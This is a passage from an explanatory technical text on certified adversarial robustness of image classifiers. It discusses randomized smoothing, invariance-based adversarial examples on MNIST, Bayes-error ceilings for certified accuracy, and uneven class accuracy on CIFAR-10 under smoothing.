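A change in the data can raise γ without any change to the model. The half-space classifier sign(x₁) has γ = 0.08 at radius 0.1 when x₁ has standard deviation 1. If new inputs lie closer to the boundary, with standard deviation 0.1, γ rises to 0.68. When a share τ of inputs comes from an unfamiliar source and the rest from the old distribution, one can prove only that the new γ is at most (1 − τ)γ + τ. With γ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, this limit is 0.145.

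Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) add in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that developers usually infer the distribution from a negligible part of the input space, and that an unlikely input can still occur. Neither a certificate for one input nor the randomised classifier's output tolerance depends on the distribution, but ordinary accuracy may still fall.

A small γ at one radius also guarantees little at a larger one. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that in many high-dimensional spaces, most inputs lie close to any set that isn't extremely rare. If every number in an input were an independent standard normal draw, an exception share of 1 per cent at radius 0.5 would become at least 99 per cent at radius 5.2, in any dimension. An input with 150,528 such numbers has a typical norm of 388, so 5.2 is a small change.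 The paper leaves open whether real images are concentrated in this way.

### A norm ball is not a set of harmless changes

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch, each with an ℓ2 norm of 19. One adds random noise that people can't see, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. A model whose prediction stays the same under every change of that size would give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch.

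Harmless changes can be just as large. Raising every colour value in a 224 × 224 photograph by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19.4, and the bird is still easy to recognise. Cullen and colleagues note that norm-based guarantees are also unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image, which changes many pixel values a lot but not what the image shows.

No choice of radius covers every harmless change to an image while excluding every change that alters its true label. Suppose the smallest change that alters the true label has norm 2, and some harmless change has norm 3. A model whose predicted label is constant up to radius 2.5 mislabels the image whose true label has changed, and its guarantee still doesn't cover the harmless change.

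A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always put images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels. One could then label any image correctly by taking one labelled example from each class and finding the nearest.

They call a change that alters the true label but not the model's answer an *invariance-based adversarial example*. They made these examples from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, their program looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for slight rotation and shifting. It then changed the test image to be as close to that one as the permitted radius allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand within the same limits.

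Forty people labelled the results, which were mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the labels for an image agreed on a new digit. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 per cent of images and the hand edits on 88 per cent. That radius is very large for these images, because it lets an attacker turn black into dark grey and white into light grey. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every black-and-white digit into the same uniform grey.

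Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at that radius. It gave the original label for 96 per cent of the program's images, as expected from its certificate, but agreed with people on only 63 per cent. On the hand-edited images it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but certified accuracy is measured against the original image's label, even when the changes to the image make that label wrong.

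Other robust models also agreed with people less often than a network with no defence. On the program's successful attacks at radius 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people 33 per cent of the time, and a network adversarially trained for that radius never did. These figures come from only a few dozen images. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust models agree with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did so less often than the undefended network.

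Smoothed classifiers on ImageNet are less exposed to this problem for now. Their certified radii are mostly below 2, and the dimension barrier keeps their ℓ∞ radii below a few brightness levels. Changes that small rarely alter which object an image shows. As radii grow, developers will need to ask people whether the images inside the ball should still have the same label.

### Where classes overlap

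Some images have no certain label. A blurred photograph may show a cat or the back of a dog, and no classifier can be right in both cases. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given data distribution, and requiring robustness raises that minimum.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and x₁ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier is sign(x₁), which is right 84.1 per cent of the time. If an attacker moves x₁ down by 0.5 for every input from the first class and up by 0.5 for every input from the second, the means become +0.5 and −0.5, and no classifier can be right more than 69.1 per cent of the time. The classifier sign(x₁) achieves this accuracy under the worst attack of radius 0.5.

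Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to calculate such a ceiling for real data. They treat robustness as requiring every point in the ball around an input to have that input's label. Where balls from different classes overlap, the labels conflict. They represent this spreading of labels by averaging the data distribution over the ball, which blurs the classes into each other. On a simple two-dimensional data set, blurring with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 5.39 to 9.66 per cent.

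They calculate the ceiling by counting every blurred input within the radius of the best decision boundary as a failure, then adding the label uncertainty of the remaining inputs. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, this limits certified accuracy to 67.49 per cent. They report that the best certified accuracy rose from 53.89 per cent in 2017 to 62.84 per cent in 2023.

The figure is an estimate, not a proven limit, because the formula measures accuracy on the blurred inputs instead of the original ones. In the example with two bell curves, it gives 68.4 per cent, slightly less than the 69.1 per cent that sign(x₁) achieves. The calculation also requires the full distribution of CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and Sun estimate this distribution from a sample, and such estimates are rough for images made of 3,072 numbers.

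Results from smoothing also cast doubt on the supposed ceiling. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.43. Interpolating between radii 0.25 and 0.5 in Zhong and Tandon's comparison gives about 69 per cent at radius 0.43 for the best methods with extra training data, above that ceiling.

Izza and Marques-Silva make a broader objection that doesn't depend on overlap. A fixed-label classifier with at least two labels can't be robust at every real-valued input, however small the radius. In one of their examples, a classifier with a single input number switches labels at about 0.6946. The training point 0.7 is robust to changes below 0.0054, but an input at the boundary is not robust at any radius. They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile.

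This conclusion follows only if a certificate must cover every input with the same radius. The definition Izza and Marques-Silva quote from Cohen and colleagues requires the prediction to be constant within "some set" around each input, and that set can shrink near the boundary. The training point's small radius is correct for that point, whatever happens at 0.6946. Allowing a share γ of exceptions or using random answers also avoids the objection. Izza and Marques-Silva are right, though, that tests on sampled inputs can't establish robustness at other inputs.

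A classifier can also abstain near the boundary. If the half-space classifier gives no answer when x₁ is between −0.05 and 0.05, no attack of size 0.1 can turn "+" into "−". It then abstains on 4 per cent of ordinary inputs, and an attacker can make it abstain on others.

### Uneven effects across classes

Smoothing can affect some classes much more than others. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that smoothing shrinks the decision region of a class that occupies a compact part of the input space. For an input near the edge of such a region, more than half of the noisy copies can fall outside it, and the vote then goes to another class.

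Smoothing can shrink or eliminate the region where a network returns a given class. Suppose a network returns A when x₁ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and B otherwise. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier returns A only between about −0.47 and 0.47. With σ = 0.75, it never returns A, because even at x₁ = 0 slightly more than half of the noisy copies fall outside the region. Smoothing doesn't shrink a half-space, because a point on its flat boundary always has half its noisy copies on each side.

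The effect is stronger in high dimensions, where the noise can leave the region in more directions. With two classes, a ball-shaped region of radius 1 disappears at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that if a class's whole region lies within the space the training images span, no image of that class can get a certificate once σ reaches 0.708. Networks with σ = 1.0 certify many images, so their regions must extend well beyond real images. Training on noisy images encourages this, because most noisy copies lie outside the space the originals span.

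The next table shows the lowest and highest class accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. For the network trained without noise, class accuracy ranged from 78 to 96 without smoothing. The other columns differ in the number of noisy copies of each image used at each training step.

| σ | Trained without noise | One noisy copy | Ten copies | Fifty copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0–100 | 67–94 | 76–96 | 68–97 |
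| 0.25 | 0–72 | 55–90 | 68–92 | 48–84 |
| 0.50 | 0–98 | 46–84 | 51–84 | 0–87 |
| 1.00 | — | 22–73 | 28–74 | 3–64 |

Training with noise removes the worst failures, but the gap between classes still grows from 27 points at σ = 0.12 to 51 points at σ = 1.0. Cats are the worst class at both noise levels. Ten noisy copies per image narrow the gap a little, but fifty widen it.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the partial repair to an opposing effect of training with noise. Compact classes have more of their examples near a boundary, so the noise pushes their regions outwards. This expansion doesn't exactly cancel the shrinking, and at high noise levels an expanded class can cover its neighbours' regions. The training loss is also computed on each noisy copy separately, while the prediction depends on the vote across copies.

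The gap clearly grows, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Noise may hide the features that distinguish cats from dogs more thoroughly than it hides the outline of a ship. The column for training without noise is even weaker evidence, because a network trained that way handles noisy images badly anyway.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the gap between classes "a serious fairness issue" that must be solved before smoothing can be fully used in practice. Certified accuracy for each class shows this gap, but γ may not, because stable mistakes don't count towards γ. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend avoiding large values of σ, but that limits the certified radius. At σ = 0.12, where the gap is smallest, 100,000 noisy copies can't certify any image beyond a radius of 0.46.
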